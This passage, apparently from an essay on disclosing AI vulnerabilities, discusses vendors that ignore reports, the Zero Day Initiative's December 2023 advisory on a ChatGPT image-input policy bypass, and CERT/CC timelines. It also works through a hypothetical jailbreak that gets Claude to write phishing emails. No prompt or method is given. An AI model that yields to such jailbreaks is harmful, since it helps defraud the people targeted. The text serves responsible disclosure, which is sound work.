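Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues also heard little back when they told several companies about a flaw in their commercial language models, and that most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

A company that rejects a report of a flaw gives a clearer answer than one that ignores it, but it then has a weak claim to control when the flaw is made public. In December 2023 OpenAI told the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of vulnerabilities from researchers, that a flaw in how ChatGPT handled pictures was outside its bounty, and promised to pass the report to the right team. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) shows that the organisation announced its intention to publish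 the next day and did so on 13 December. The advisory gives both 21 November and 5 December as the date of the report, so OpenAI had either 22 days or eight. Eight days would have given the other team very little time.

Suppose the doctoral student emails Anthropic about her phishing jailbreak and hears nothing. If she follows the fixed-period approach, she names a publication date in her first email, sends a reminder before that date, and then publishes. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a company can't extend the period by not replying. She can also ask CERT/CC for help, as its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* suggests. The centre may decline the case. If it accepts and Anthropic still doesn't answer, it will try to alert other companies that depend on the product.

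If she thinks she needs Anthropic's agreement, she has to keep waiting and try other addresses. Silence is not written confirmation, so she may never be able to publish. She would be giving up a lot to keep a safe harbour that probably doesn't cover her jailbreak.

Withholding only the method seems the best choice for her. She could publish that a named version of Claude wrote phishing emails in 10 of 200 attempts, that she reported this on a certain date, and that she got no reply. She would offer the prompt to Anthropic and CERT/CC in confidence. She could ask CERT/CC for help after two or three weeks of silence and publish the notice after 90 days. Before publishing, she should check whether the jailbreak still works, although every new test is another violation on her account.

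If the same jailbreak also gets Claude to answer questions about pathogens, the researcher should leave that out of the public notice until the flaw is fixed. She should report it to a government body that tests models, and try others if the first isn't interested.
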